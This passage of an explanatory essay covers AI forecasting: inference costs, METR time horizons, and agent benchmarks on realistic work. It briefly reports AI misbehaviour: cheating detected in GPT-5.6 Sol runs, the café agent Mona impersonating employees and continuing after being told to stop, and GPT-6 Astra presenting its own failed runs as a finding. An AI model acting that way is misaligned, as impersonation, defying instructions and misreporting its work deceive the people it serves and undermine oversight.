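Epoch AI imagined that the first AI able to build the web interface for a complex economic model would cost $50,000 per attempt. If the same job takes an engineer a working month at $120 an hour, it costs about $20,000. If the AI succeeds half the time and the company can recognise failures cheaply, each success costs $100,000, five times the engineer's price. If AI prices fall fivefold a year, the AI will match the engineer's price one year after it can first do the job. That lag shrinks to about eight months if prices fall tenfold a year and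 grows to about a year and a half if they fall threefold.

A one-year lag equals about two doublings of the time horizon, which is substantial but smaller than the disagreements over the required horizon. There is no lag if the agent is cheaper from the start, as the Redwood Research figure suggests. A company may also accept much higher prices for its most valuable work. An AI company that spends $2 million a year on a researcher, or about $1,000 an hour, would have saved money even at o3's $350 if o3 could have done the job.

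Ord's worry that the lag will keep growing depends on the hourly cost of the best models. If every year that cost doubled relative to human wages and the price of a fixed capability fell fivefold, the lag would grow by about five months a year. The horizon that companies could afford would then double every 243 days if METR's measured horizon doubled every 170. If the hourly cost stayed constant relative to wages, the two horizons would grow at the same rate.

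The lag starts only when a model first succeeds at a task. In a July 2026 review of ways to score agents, METR (2026) noted that new models seem to make the most difference when spending is high, so the date of first success on the longest tasks still depends mostly on training.

### How many AI researchers a laboratory could run

Running costs also limit how much AI labour a company can use to speed up its own research. Suppose a laboratory spends $1 billion a year on agents and a working year has 2,000 hours. At $350 an hour, that buys about 1,400 working years of labour. At GPT-5's $13 an hour, it buys about 38,000, and at 3% of an engineer's rate, about 139,000. A laboratory also pays less than its customers to run its own models. Wiblin put Anthropic's gross margin on inference at over 70% in May 2026, which would put its costs below 30% of what it charges.

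But researchers also need compute for experiments, and that can cost far more than the thinking. METR (2026) tested this in July on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. METR estimated that people need around 16 hours, or roughly $2,500, to make training 1% faster, based on interviews with two prolific contributors and an AI model's estimates of the work behind past entries. It then ran agents starting from a March 2026 record and looked for the budget at which an agent and a person would achieve the same improvement. METR calls this budget the expenditure horizon, and agents are the better value only below it.

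The estimated horizons ranged from zero to about $3,000. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 appeared to make progress, but the gains disappeared when METR rechecked their final versions. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, GPT-5.5 made training about 1% faster and Claude Opus 4.8 about 1.5%, while people had put an estimated $250,000 worth of work into the contest so far. The contest's maintainer thought about 70% of the best models' changes were good enough to include.

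Experiments accounted for 70% to 90% of the cost of most runs, so making the agents' inference free would have saved only 10% to 30%. If a laboratory's costs were split the same way, $1 billion would pay for a tenth to a third as many agents as the calculation above suggests. METR thought its setup wasted compute, because the agents always had four groups of chips available and ran more experiments than they needed.

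Still, METR expected that cheaper runs would not change the expenditure horizons dramatically, because the agents' progress had levelled off. Ability limited the agents more than price did on this task, since they seem able to find only certain kinds of improvement and a second run doesn't produce another gain of the same size.

These results come from agents working alone on a model far smaller than commercial ones, and the estimate of human cost is very uncertain. The results don't contradict the research speed-up that METR later estimated at Anthropic, where people work alongside newer models. METR's runs did not include Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol or Claude Opus 5. The Decoder reported Anthropic's claim that Opus 5 gets similar results with 26% fewer steps. That would make each run cheaper, but its expenditure horizon wouldn't rise much unless Opus 5 also found improvements that Opus 4.8 couldn't.

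## Measured capability trends against expectations of faster progress

Weak returns to pretraining and the high cost of RL and inference are reasons progress might slow. By mid-2025 forecasters could also check how fast models were improving, and most looked at METR's time horizons. The horizons had been growing somewhat faster than their long-run average, yet several forecasters took them as a reason to push their timelines later.

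### How METR measures a time horizon

METR tests models on automatically graded tasks with clear goals, mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that it pays professionals with about five years' experience on average to do the tasks as quickly as they can. METR uses the geometric mean of the successful times as the task's length. Where it has no reliable human times, it uses experts' estimates or times from its quality checks. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) reported that task length strongly predicts whether a model succeeds.

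A model then attempts every task six times, with tools and a limit on tokens, and METR's staff look for runs in which it cheated. Finally METR fits a curve to the results. In simplified form, the curve is

$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

where $t$ is the time a person needs, $h$ is the model's 50% horizon, and $\beta$ sets how quickly success falls off on longer tasks. METR's first figures for GPT-5, which tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, posted on the forum LessWrong, were 137 minutes at 50% success and 25 minutes at 80%. Those two numbers imply a $\beta$ of about 0.8. The curve then gives GPT-5 an 86% chance on a 15-minute task and a 26% chance on an eight-hour one.

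A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people about two hours, and agents usually finish them several times faster. The people METR times start each task without prior context, as a new hire or freelancer would. METR thinks its times probably overstate what an expert on the project would need, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean that the model can replace two hours of an experienced employee's day.

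METR had few long tasks in 2025. Of its original 170 tasks, 14 took people eight hours or more. *How to game the METR plot*, a post from late 2025, counted only 14 tasks between one and four hours, the range that decided most of that year's results. Solving one more of the tasks in that range raises a model's success rate there by about seven percentage points.

Errors in METR's estimates of how long tasks take people affect the trend less than they affect any single time horizon. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) re-ran the analysis with these times treated as uncertain instead of fixed, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. If the people METR timed were consistently faster or slower than typical, the horizons themselves could shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, equivalent to about seven months of progress at 170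 days per doubling. One untested possibility is that METR's strongest people attempted the hardest tasks, which would make those tasks look too short and could distort the doubling time as well.

### The 2025 series

METR measured the 2025 models on the original tasks, then remeasured some of them in January 2026 on an enlarged set of 228 tasks. The table gives their 50% time horizons in minutes.

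| Model | Released (2025) | Original tasks | Enlarged tasks | 95% interval, enlarged tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February | 56 | 60 | 32 to 106 |
| o3 | April | 94 | 121 | 74 to 201 |
| Claude Opus 4 | May | 86 | 101 | 58 to 170 |
| Grok 4 | July | 109 | | |
| GPT-5 | August | 138 | 214 | 117 to 480 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September | 122 | | |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November | 173 | | |
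| Claude Opus 4.5 | November | 289 | 320 | 170 to 729 |

On the original tasks, the horizon grew at a rate of one doubling every 68 days from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to o3, and one every 204 days from o3 to GPT-5. The second rate is almost exactly the historical average. By August the data looked like one large step followed by progress at the usual rate.

On the enlarged task set, GPT-5's horizon estimate is 55% higher and o3's is only 29% higher, so the doubling time between them becomes 137 days. From o3 to Claude Opus 4.5, the doubling time is 137 days on the original tasks and 158 on the enlarged set. The step at o3 is visible in both sets, but the return to the old pace mostly isn't. Each doubling time is calculated from two models whose horizon estimates have wide intervals, so the evidence for a step was always weak.

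### Greenblatt's arithmetic

Greenblatt's Redwood Research post of 20 August 2025 used the original figures, the only ones available at the time. He had thought an eight-hour horizon plausible by then, but that was 3.5 times GPT-5's horizon, or 1.8 doublings away. He estimated a doubling time of about 135 days for 2025 up to that point, compared with 185 in 2024 and 210 historically. That made progress roughly 50% faster than the long-run rate, though he noted that a one-time bump at o3 could account for all of the difference.

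He projected that at 170 days per doubling, GPT-5's horizon would reach about 80 hours, or two working weeks, around the start of 2028. An early date for full automation would probably require month-long tasks at 80% reliability by then. Redwood Research estimated that this would take a doubling time of 96 days, or nine doublings in a little over 28 months. Starting from GPT-5's 80% horizon of 25 minutes and counting a month as 167 hours gives 8.6 doublings of 100 days each, so the counting method makes little difference.

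The probability of a very early date fell because the observed 135 days was much slower than 96 days, even though it was faster than the historical trend.

### How an above-average year can lengthen a forecast

Suppose a forecaster starts 2025 with two hypotheses. Under "fast", RL scales up so well that the horizon jumps, and AI research is automated by 2029 with 50% probability. Under "trend", progress continues at about its usual rate, and the probability is 10%. The forecaster gives "fast" 40% and "trend" 60%:

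$$0.4 \times 50\% + 0.6 \times 10\% = 26\%$$

The year then turns out somewhat better than the old average, but the jump doesn't come. If this cuts "fast" to 10%, the total becomes

$$0.1 \times 50\% + 0.9 \times 10\% = 14\%$$

The forecaster has seen above-average progress and has nearly halved the chance of an early arrival.

Lowering the probability of "fast" from 40% to 10% requires evidence six times as likely under "trend" as under "fast". The August 2025 figures were arguably that strong, because the interval for GPT-5's horizon ran from 68 to 281 minutes, well short of eight hours. On the enlarged task set, the interval reaches 480 minutes, or eight hours. If the revised data were only twice as likely under "trend", "fast" would fall to 25% and the total to 20%.

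A good year should also raise the probability under "trend", because the trend now looks steeper. If that probability rises from 10% to 15% while the weight on "fast" falls to 10%, the total is 18.5%, still below 26%. The probability under "trend" would have to reach 23% to cancel the loss. For a later date, such as 2033, "trend" supplies more of the total, so a steeper trend could more easily outweigh the missing jump. Greenblatt judged that it didn't, but this is the easiest part of his argument to dispute.

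### Other measures of the year

Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines scores from many benchmarks on one scale, so it depends less on a handful of tasks. Using data up to December 2025, Epoch AI found that the best score had grown by roughly 15 points a year since April 2024, about 90% faster than before. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses a rule of thumb that five points correspond to one doubling of the 80% horizon. By that rule, the horizon doubles every 122 days at the recent pace, compared with about 230 days at the earlier one. The recent rate agrees with METR's trend partly because the rule is based on models that METR had measured.

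The index began rising faster in 2024, and extrapolating the new trend in January 2025 would have given a roughly accurate forecast for the rest of the year. Forecasters who were disappointed by progress in 2025 had expected a second acceleration.

*AI 2027* depicts accelerating AI progress. When the AI Futures Project graded the scenario's predictions for 2025, it found that progress on the measurable ones was about 65% as fast as predicted. In the scenario, AI is close to automating coding about 22 months after publication, in early 2027. At 65% of the predicted pace, this would take 34 months, which moves the date to early 2028. The delay is about a year if the ratio stays constant, but there is little reason to expect a constant ratio in a scenario where progress accelerates.

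Readers had begun checking the scenario's predictions much earlier. In the thread that tdo started, one commenter noted that the scenario's forecasting curve had an 80% horizon of four hours at the end of 2025, eight times GPT-5's. He did not expect any model to reach that in 2025, and he called this strong evidence against doubling times that keep shortening. No model did reach it that year, but Naam puts the 80% horizon of Claude Mythos Preview, from spring 2026, at four hours, so the curve was only about three months early. This comparison slightly understates the curve's error, because METR's enlarged task set gives recent models longer horizons.

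Epoch AI also reviewed a survey of 421 people's forecasts for 2025. The AI Digest, a site that explains AI trends, had recruited most of the respondents. They were mostly junior and had short timelines. Half of them expected that by 2030 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people.

| Measure | At the time of the survey | Median forecast for 2025 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
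| RE-Bench (machine learning research problems; 1 = human experts) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software bugs) | 55% (72% after o3) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% (24% after o3) | 40% | 40.7% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

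These forecasters expected rapid progress, and the results mostly matched their expectations. Of the five benchmarks, only SWE-bench Verified was clearly below the median forecast. People also often used it to judge *AI 2027*, which had predicted a score of 85% by mid-2025, when the best result was about 75%. A reader who followed only that benchmark would have been more pessimistic about the year's progress than the other four justified.

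The forecasters underestimated revenue by almost half. Part of the error came from the survey's outdated starting figure, which was OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. Epoch AI calculated that the companies' revenue was about $6.4 billion when the year began. Tripling that, the top of the range many respondents had in mind, would still give only $19.2 billion, but revenue actually grew 4.8-fold.

Revenue doesn't measure how fast capability grows, so the surprise is weak evidence about the doubling time. It does count against the idea that 2025's benchmark gains were useless to customers. Respondents with timelines before 2030 did about as well on the survey as those with timelines after 2030. Epoch AI pointed out that people can agree on next year's scores while disagreeing about how much those scores matter.

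### METR's revisions

METR published new doubling times with the enlarged task set.

| Models released since | Doubling time, original tasks | Doubling time, enlarged tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| 2023 | 165 days (129 to 211) | 131 days (107 to 161) |
| 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The long-run figure hardly moved, partly because METR kept its old estimates for the three oldest models. The recent trend steepened because the estimated horizons of two GPT-4 versions fell by 35% and 57%, while those of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 rose. METR thought the new tasks probably came from a slightly different distribution of difficulty, so some of the change reflects the choice of tasks. It had human completion times for only 5 of the 31 tasks lasting eight hours or more, and estimated the times for the rest.

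Most of the shift since August 2025 did not depend on the new tasks, though. Even on the original set, the doubling time since 2024 was down to 109 days by January, much shorter than Greenblatt's figures of 185 days for 2024 and 135 for 2025. This is most likely because the data now included Claude Opus 4.5 and other models from the end of the year. In a METR (2026) note that month, one of the method's main developers gave a similar rate, about a sixfold increase in nine months, or a doubling every 106 days. He also warned that many readers overstated the precision of the measurements.

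A correction in March worked in the other direction. METR had made a mistake in its regularisation, the penalty that keeps a fitted curve from taking extreme shapes. Fixing it cut recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20% and affected earlier models less (METR, 2026). A 20% cut is about a third of a doubling. If it applied in full to Claude Opus 4.5 and not at all to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the doubling time between them would lengthen from 113 days to 130. In the same post, METR noted that results were becoming more sensitive to such modelling choices as fewer tasks remained that models could fail.

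METR (2026) had already described the enlarged set as nearly saturated in its February progress report. In May, when it added Claude Mythos Preview at a horizon of at least 16 hours, it warned on the chart that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. In June, METR (2026) found that the result for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how it treated cheating, which it detected more often in this model than in any other public model it had tested with its standard set-up. By September, when METR (2026) evaluated Claude Opus 5.5 before release, it was using five difficult long tasks and asking directly whether the model would speed up AI research.

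*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's newest update, appeared on 20 November. It added more open-ended work and tasks that would take people far longer than the old ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relayed a report in MIT Technology Review. Progress on checkable tasks still looked exponential. Models were weaker where success depends on judgement, and METR's staff found none of the evaluations that AIs designed for them useful.

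### Does "slower than hoped" survive?

Measured progress from January to August 2025 was slower than hoped. No model had an eight-hour time horizon by August, and GPT-5's revised figure of 214 minutes is still 1.2 doublings short of that. Models did reach eight hours, but later than hoped. METR put Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, at about 12 hours.

The 170-day doubling time underestimated progress over the following months. At that rate, GPT-5's revised horizon of 214 minutes would have grown to less than 10 hours by April 2026, but Claude Mythos Preview had a horizon of at least 16 hours. Reaching 16 hours in eight months takes a doubling every 112 days, and the true rate was probably faster because 16 hours is a lower bound. Greenblatt's condition for an early date is therefore easier to meet. Starting from an 80% horizon of four hours in April 2026, reaching month-long tasks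 by the start of 2028 takes 5.4 doublings of about 118 days each, instead of the 96 days he calculated in 2025.

METR's November assessment of Anthropic found progress running at about 1.9 times its earlier rate, with a wider range of 1.3 to 3 times. This could also make 2025 look slow in hindsight, because the comparison period ran from March 2024 to October 2025. METR acknowledged that growth in that period might have been unusually low, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reported. METR also noted that the index covers easily checked tasks and might overstate the real improvement.

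Outsiders can't test much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quoted a sceptic who thought the report was "missing too much", and METR's Ajeya Cotra agreed that the debate needed far more concrete evidence. Naam argues that much of Anthropic's public acceleration came from catching up with its competitors. He also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that faster growth in spending and other inputs explained much of it, though METR had ruled out faster growth in compute as the cause. Zvi conceded that the results from public models alone are consistent with a single jump at Claude Mythos Preview. He thinks the evidence for a sustained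 acceleration depends on the unreleased models, whose scores come from inside the company.

The AI Futures Project now judges its scenario very differently from when it graded 2025, but the two judgments measure different things. The 65% figure for 2025 covers benchmark scores and similar quantities, on which progress was slower than the scenario predicted. The more recent judgment is about research speed. Zvi's *Quickly, There's No Time* quotes Lifland saying that, if METR is right, AI is already speeding up research as much as the scenario predicted for five months later. Within a year, progress was behind the scenario on one measure and apparently ahead on the other, which makes the scenario a poor basis for a precise date.

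### The doubling time and whether it shortens

All of this evidence bears mainly on the doubling time, and it supports a shorter one than most forecasters used in late 2025. Whether each doubling also takes less time than the one before is a separate question. Greenblatt doubted a strong version of this effect, partly because the horizon had already doubled many times and a plain exponential still fitted the data well. He also thought that people need new skills to go from a week's work to several months', but that someone who can handle a few months' work can handle a few years'. If that threshold comes even later for AIs, doubling times would also start to shorten later.

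The doubling times of 196, 131 and 89 days could reflect either steady shortening or a single change of pace in 2024. A fit that starts in 2019 mixes slow years with fast ones, and later starting points leave out more of the slow years. Distinguishing steady shortening from a single change requires good measurements over several more doublings, but METR's tasks stopped giving reliable measurements at 16 hours.

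The acceleration at Anthropic also doesn't settle whether horizons grow faster than exponentially in effective compute, as Lifland claims. If AI is speeding up research, effective compute itself grows faster, so the doubling time in days falls even if each doubling needs as much compute as the last.

Whether the doubling time is 170 days or closer to 120 matters more for now. Starting from a four-hour horizon at 80% success in April 2026, models would reach month-long tasks in October 2028 with a 170-day doubling time and in January 2028 with a 120-day one. Both dates are for self-contained tasks that a program can grade.

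## Agents on realistic work, and explanations of the gap from benchmarks

Few jobs consist of self-contained tasks that a program can grade. Software maintainers want code that other people can read and extend, and a client wants an advertisement that looks professional. In 2025 several groups tested AI agents on more realistic work, and most scores were far below those on ordinary benchmarks. A forecaster who decides that METR's graph overstates what agents can do in a real job can correct for this by raising the required horizon.

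### The same code with two graders

METR's *Research Update* (August 2025) isolates the effect of the grader by grading the same code in two ways. An agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had a time horizon of about an hour, attempted 18 requested changes from two large open-source projects, stdlib-js and hypothesis, without seeing the tests that the original programmers had written. The projects' maintainers had needed between 20 minutes and four hours for each change, and 1.3 hours on average.

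The agent's code passed all of those tests in 38% of attempts, with a 95% interval of 19% to 57%. METR staff then read 15 of the submissions and judged that the projects could accept none of them as they stood. The table gives the share of submissions with each fault.

| Fault | Passed the tests (4 submissions) | Failed the tests (11 submissions) |
|---|---|---|
| Core function missing or wrong | 25% | 100% |
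| Too few tests for the new code | 100% | 91% |
| Poor or missing documentation | 75% | 89% |
| Formatting or typing errors | 75% | 73% |
| Other problems with code quality | 50% | 64% |

Apart from the core function, code that passed had roughly as many faults as code that failed. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes to repair a passing submission, about a third of the average time taken to make a change from scratch. METR called these estimates very rough, and its reviewers had not written the original code.

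Mature projects with hundreds of contributors have stricter standards than most software projects, so agents may do better elsewhere. METR used a simple agent and thought that better tools or project-specific instructions could close some of the gap. None of the 15 submissions was acceptable, but with a sample this small, the true acceptance rate could be as high as 18% at 95% confidence.

METR's success curve can turn these rates into approximate horizons. If every change takes a person 1.3 hours, and success falls with task length as steeply as it did for GPT-5, a 38% pass rate implies a horizon of 42 minutes and an 18% acceptance rate implies 12 minutes. The gap is 1.8 doublings, or ten months at 170 days per doubling. If the true acceptance rate was 5%, the horizon was only two minutes and the gap was 4.4 doublings, or two years. So even the 18% rate, the more favourable to the agent,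 adds ten months to a forecast based on benchmark scores alone.

The gap in software looks smaller in 2026. Greenblatt estimates that horizons on randomly chosen tasks inside AI companies are a third to a half of METR's figure, which implies a gap of 1 to 1.6 doublings. Wiblin also reported Anthropic's claims that Claude's success rate on its harder, open-ended programming tasks had risen from 10% to 75% in nine months, and that staff now rated Claude's code as equal in quality to their own. The code-quality claim comes from a staff survey, and people tend to overestimate how much AI helps them.

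### Freelance projects and office tasks

Two broader tests followed in autumn 2025. OpenAI released GDPval in September. In October, *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tested agents on projects that freelancers had already completed. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) compared the two with a third test, APEX-Agents, from the company Mercor.

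| | Remote Labor Index | GDPval | APEX-Agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 240 | 1,320 | 480 |
| Source | Mostly past freelance projects | Experts in 44 occupations wrote them | Bankers, consultants and lawyers wrote them |
| Typical output | Video, audio, design, 3D models | Documents and spreadsheets | Text answers |
| Average human time | 29 hours | 7 hours | 2 hours |
| Grader | People compare the result with the freelancer's | Experts compare the result with another expert's | An AI checks a list of required facts |
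| Best score, February 2026 | 4% | 74% | 30% |

Agents' scores did not fall steadily as tasks got longer. They did best on tasks of medium length, and worse on the shortest tasks than on the seven-hour ones. APEX-Agents puts each task in a file system full of irrelevant documents, which may explain part of its lower score. But its tasks were also revised to be harder for models, so the effect of the irrelevant documents alone is unknown.

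For the Remote Labor Index, Mazeika and colleagues bought samples of freelancers' past work, along with the clients' briefs and input files. Three people decided by majority whether a reasonable client would accept each AI result as the commissioned work. In October 2025 the best agent, Manus, succeeded on six of the 240 projects (2.5%), and the weakest, Gemini 2.5 Pro, succeeded on two. Manus's successes were mostly on cheap projects, so they made up 1.2% of the total value ($1,720 of $143,991).

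The evaluators judged 46% of the results poor in quality and 36% incomplete, and 18% had corrupted files. Some videos ran for eight seconds when the client had asked for eight minutes. Agents did well on sound effects, logos, report writing and code for interactive charts.

The index leaves out work that involves talking to the client or working in a team, and anything the graders couldn't judge in a web viewer, such as back-end programming, the code that runs on a company's servers. This weights it towards visual and audio work, where current models are weak. A low score is therefore useful for judging claims that AI will soon do all remote work, but it is weak evidence about how soon AI could do an AI company's programming.

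The first round of tests probably also understated what the agents could do. Brand and Burnham reported that agents had one hour per project and little relevant software. The organisers later extended the time limit and installed more programs, but Claude Opus 4.5 still scored only 3.75%, according to the test's public leaderboard, Scale AI's *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*.

Scores rose quickly after that. In July 2026, the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported 6.3% for GPT-5.5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 15.8% for Claude Fable 5. Agents now had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional programs and a graphics chip if the project needed one. A second agent criticised each result so that the first could revise it. The organisers allowed $50 per project, or $150 for Fable 5 because its tokens cost more. These changes make it impossible to tell how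 much of the sixfold rise since October came from better models.

According to a Chinese news report, 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), US export controls interrupted Fable 5's evaluation after 218 of 240 projects, when its score was 16.1%. Counting the 22 missing projects as failures would have given 14.6%, still the highest score by a wide margin. The current score of 15.8% matches 38 successes out of 240, so the organisers may have since finished the evaluation.

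The Remote Labor Index scores can't be converted into a time horizon, because METR's method assumes that longer tasks are harder, which holds for programming but apparently not for this mixture of work. The Center for AI Safety found that agents' success rates stayed flat or rose slightly as the time a project had taken a person increased. For example, the agents can't transcribe music, which a skilled professional does quickly, but a model can make some digital art in minutes that takes a person hours. Forecasters therefore can't use the index to work out how many doublings to add to a forecast.

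### AI graders on GDPval

GDPval covers 44 occupations in the nine industries that contribute most to US economic output, with 30 tasks for each occupation. A typical task is to prepare a medical equipment supplier's price quotation or a report on an insurance claim. When OpenAI released GDPval, the best models beat the human expert about 40% of the time, according to Wiblin. By February 2026, GPT-5.2 Pro won 60% of comparisons and tied another 14%.

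Wiblin reported a more dramatic figure from July 2026, with graders preferring a human's answer to Fable 5's less than 5% of the time. These graders were AI models, whereas people had graded the original results. A separate version of the test, GDPval-AA, also uses an AI judge. In February it did not compare models with human work, so it could only rank them against each other.

The Remote Labor Index shows how far an AI judge can go wrong. The Center for AI Safety built one that opened the files and inspected them as a client would. The organisers adjusted its strictness until it agreed with people about four earlier models, at an average success rate of around 3%. They then applied it to models it had not seen:

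| Model | Human graders | AI judge | Overstatement |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 17.9% | 2.9 times |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 18.8% | 2.3 times |

In one project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to make an attractive picture of a bathroom and delivered it with a crude 3D model that looked nothing like the picture. A grader has to open the 3D file to notice the mismatch, and current AI models are poor at operating that kind of software. The judge still ranked the AI models in nearly the right order, with a rank correlation of 0.90.

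AI graders may judge GDPval's documents more accurately than 3D models, which are harder for an AI to inspect. OpenAI's automated grader agreed with experts only about five percentage points less often than experts agreed with each other. Wiblin added that models must have improved a lot, because less than a year earlier AI graders still preferred the human answers. Fable 5 very likely beats GPT-5.2 on these tasks, but the result doesn't establish that human experts would prefer its work 95% of the time.

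Even a model with a perfect score on GDPval would leave much of each job undone. Each prompt contains or points to everything needed for the task, and the model answers once. Brand and Burnham noted that ordinary work involves long exchanges to find out what somebody wants, and depends on background such as a company's policies and strategy. They expected high-scoring models to change jobs as coding agents changed programming, with people spending more time delegating and checking.

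### Putting an agent in charge

Vending-Bench 2 tests models on a simulated job instead of a single task. A model receives $500 and runs a vending machine. Its score is its final balance, so the test needs no grader. Wiblin reported in July 2026 that models were finishing with about $10,000, up from about $1,000 a year earlier. The test's creators thought a good human player would make more than $60,000.

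He doubted that the score meant much. The best strategy is a strange one, talking suppliers into nearly free stock and selling only high-margin items, and models rarely stop to look for it. Some newer models also do worse because their developers trained them to avoid ruthless business tactics. A falling score can therefore reflect better behaviour, and it is hard to tell how much more able a model is from the fact that it made six times more money.

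The company Andon Labs went further and put agents in charge of two real businesses. Mona, an agent running a café in Stockholm, hired two baristas, arranged electricity and broadband, and applied to the police for outdoor seating. It also invented a floor plan for that application and ordered 120 eggs for a café that had no way to cook them. It impersonated an Andon Labs employee to try to get an alcohol licence, and when the company told it to stop, it tried again under another employee's name. After two months the café had sold $10,378 worth of food and drink, and its bank balance had fallen from $18,000 to $2,000.

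A Claude-based agent called Luna ran a shop in San Francisco, whose funds fell from $94,000 to $64,000 in about three months, mostly because of rent. Wiblin thought Luna managed daily operations fairly well but gave almost no thought to long-term strategy. Most new cafés fail too, so losing money alone doesn't distinguish these agents from people, and their mistakes are better evidence than their accounts.

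AA-Briefcase, released just before Wiblin recorded his episode, tests models on about a month's work in fields such as product management, with thousands of messy files and stakeholders who want different things. The best model, Fable 5, met every requirement of a task only around 3% of the time.

Epoch AI tried the same idea on its own staff's work. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave models jobs such as designing graphics and planning research, and graded the results as they would an employee's. Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra did best, meeting 65% of the requirements on average. The work on every task would still have needed revision. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on answer length so low that 22% of runs returned nothing, then presented the failures as an important finding about the models it was testing.

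The models did better on well-defined work like data analysis than on work that required judgement. Hong and colleagues had removed one task, making a basic chart, because Fable 5.1 usually got it right the first time and Epoch AI had partly automated that step. In a later round, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models, and none met the employee standard. The two models named in the title had the highest scores on Epoch AI's own index of general capability.

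Agents do worse on these tests when graders require a complete job than when they give partial credit. On Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1*, a set of 122 professional tasks with checkable outcomes, the leading model scored 77.4% with partial credit but passed only 45.9% of tasks. A model can do most of the work on many professional tasks and still need someone to finish nearly all of them. As it improves, the number of tasks it finishes can rise quickly even if the average quality of its attempts rises slowly.

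### Learning on the job

The best-known explanation for the gap in 2025 was Patel's argument, made in June, that models cannot learn on the job. His essay on the Dwarkesh Podcast (2025) site drew on more than a hundred hours of building tools for his own podcast. He rated models "5/10" at rewriting transcripts and picking out clips, which are short tasks that involve only language. They improved within a session after he corrected a few paragraphs, but lost what they had learned when the session ended.

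He compared this to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away at the first mistake and handing the next one written notes. Longer instructions and automatic summaries of past sessions are like those notes. He thought they would work poorly outside software engineering, a field where most of what matters is already text. If AI progress stopped, he expected fewer than a quarter of white-collar jobs to disappear.

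Patel's dates were less pessimistic than his argument suggests. He chose 2028 for an AI that could do a small business's taxes from start to finish, including chasing missing receipts. He gave even odds that by 2032 an AI would learn any white-collar job as easily as a person does. He also expected a sudden jump in usefulness once models could learn this way, because copies working in different jobs could pool what they had learned.

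Greenblatt replied in the comments on the Dwarkesh Podcast essay that people probably learn at work by noticing that something went well or badly and adjusting, which is roughly what RL does. In his view, models judge their own work less reliably and learn less from each example, but these are differences of degree and both were shrinking. He also argued that something other than learning on the job usually holds models back, since they could not yet match a human software engineer given three hours, which is too little time to learn a job.

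In a different reply, an *AI 2027* co-author said he expected automated coding first, around early 2028, and thought it would speed up research so much that on-the-job learning would follow within the same year. He and Patel roughly agreed about when AI could do taxes, but their dates for on-the-job learning were about four years apart, mostly because they expected research speed-ups of different sizes.

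On-the-job learning can also lengthen the time horizon that a forecast requires. METR times people who are new to each project, and Wiblin thought that somebody who knew the project well might finish in as little as a tenth of the time in some cases. In those cases, a ten-hour horizon on METR's tasks equals only one hour of an experienced employee's work. The required horizon is then ten times longer, which adds 3.3 doublings, or about a year and a half at 170 days each. A factor of two or three seems a more sensible average for a whole job, and that adds about six to nine months.

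### Skills that did not carry over

A second explanation is that RL on mathematics and code did not carry over to messier work. Earlier training to follow instructions had carried over to almost everything users asked for, so there was hope that RL would too. But according to 80,000 Hours, reasoning models got much better at mathematics, logic and programming without becoming able to book a flight or organise an event.

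METR's comparison fits this explanation. Automatic tests, the usual signal in RL on code, reward working core functionality, which the agent often produced. They don't reward readable documentation, and the agent's documentation was poor. The explanation also accounts for the weakness at business strategy, where the results of a decision may take months to appear and even then nobody can be sure the decision was right.

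Patel gave reasons to expect slow progress on operating a computer as an office worker does. An agent may have to work for two hours before anyone can see whether it succeeded, and the steps involve images, which need more computation than text. There is also no large collection of recorded computer use to learn from, as there was of text. He pointed out that even RL on mathematics and code, which looks simple in hindsight, took two years after GPT-4.

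Developers could get around this problem by using an AI judge to grade messy work during training. METR raised this possibility in its August 2025 update and said that if such judges worked well, the gap was less likely to be a lasting barrier. The Remote Labor Index judge gives mixed evidence. It could tell better models from worse ones, which is most of what training needs. But it passed two or three times as many results as it should have, and training against it would reward more bathroom pictures that hide a crude 3D model.

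If training one skill doesn't improve others, developers have to train each skill separately, and progress depends on where they spend money. They have spent the most on programming, which supports forecasts of automated coding. A forecast of AI that can do any job needs a further assumption, either that the list of separate skills is short or that AI itself will speed up the work of training them.

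### The winter of 2025–26

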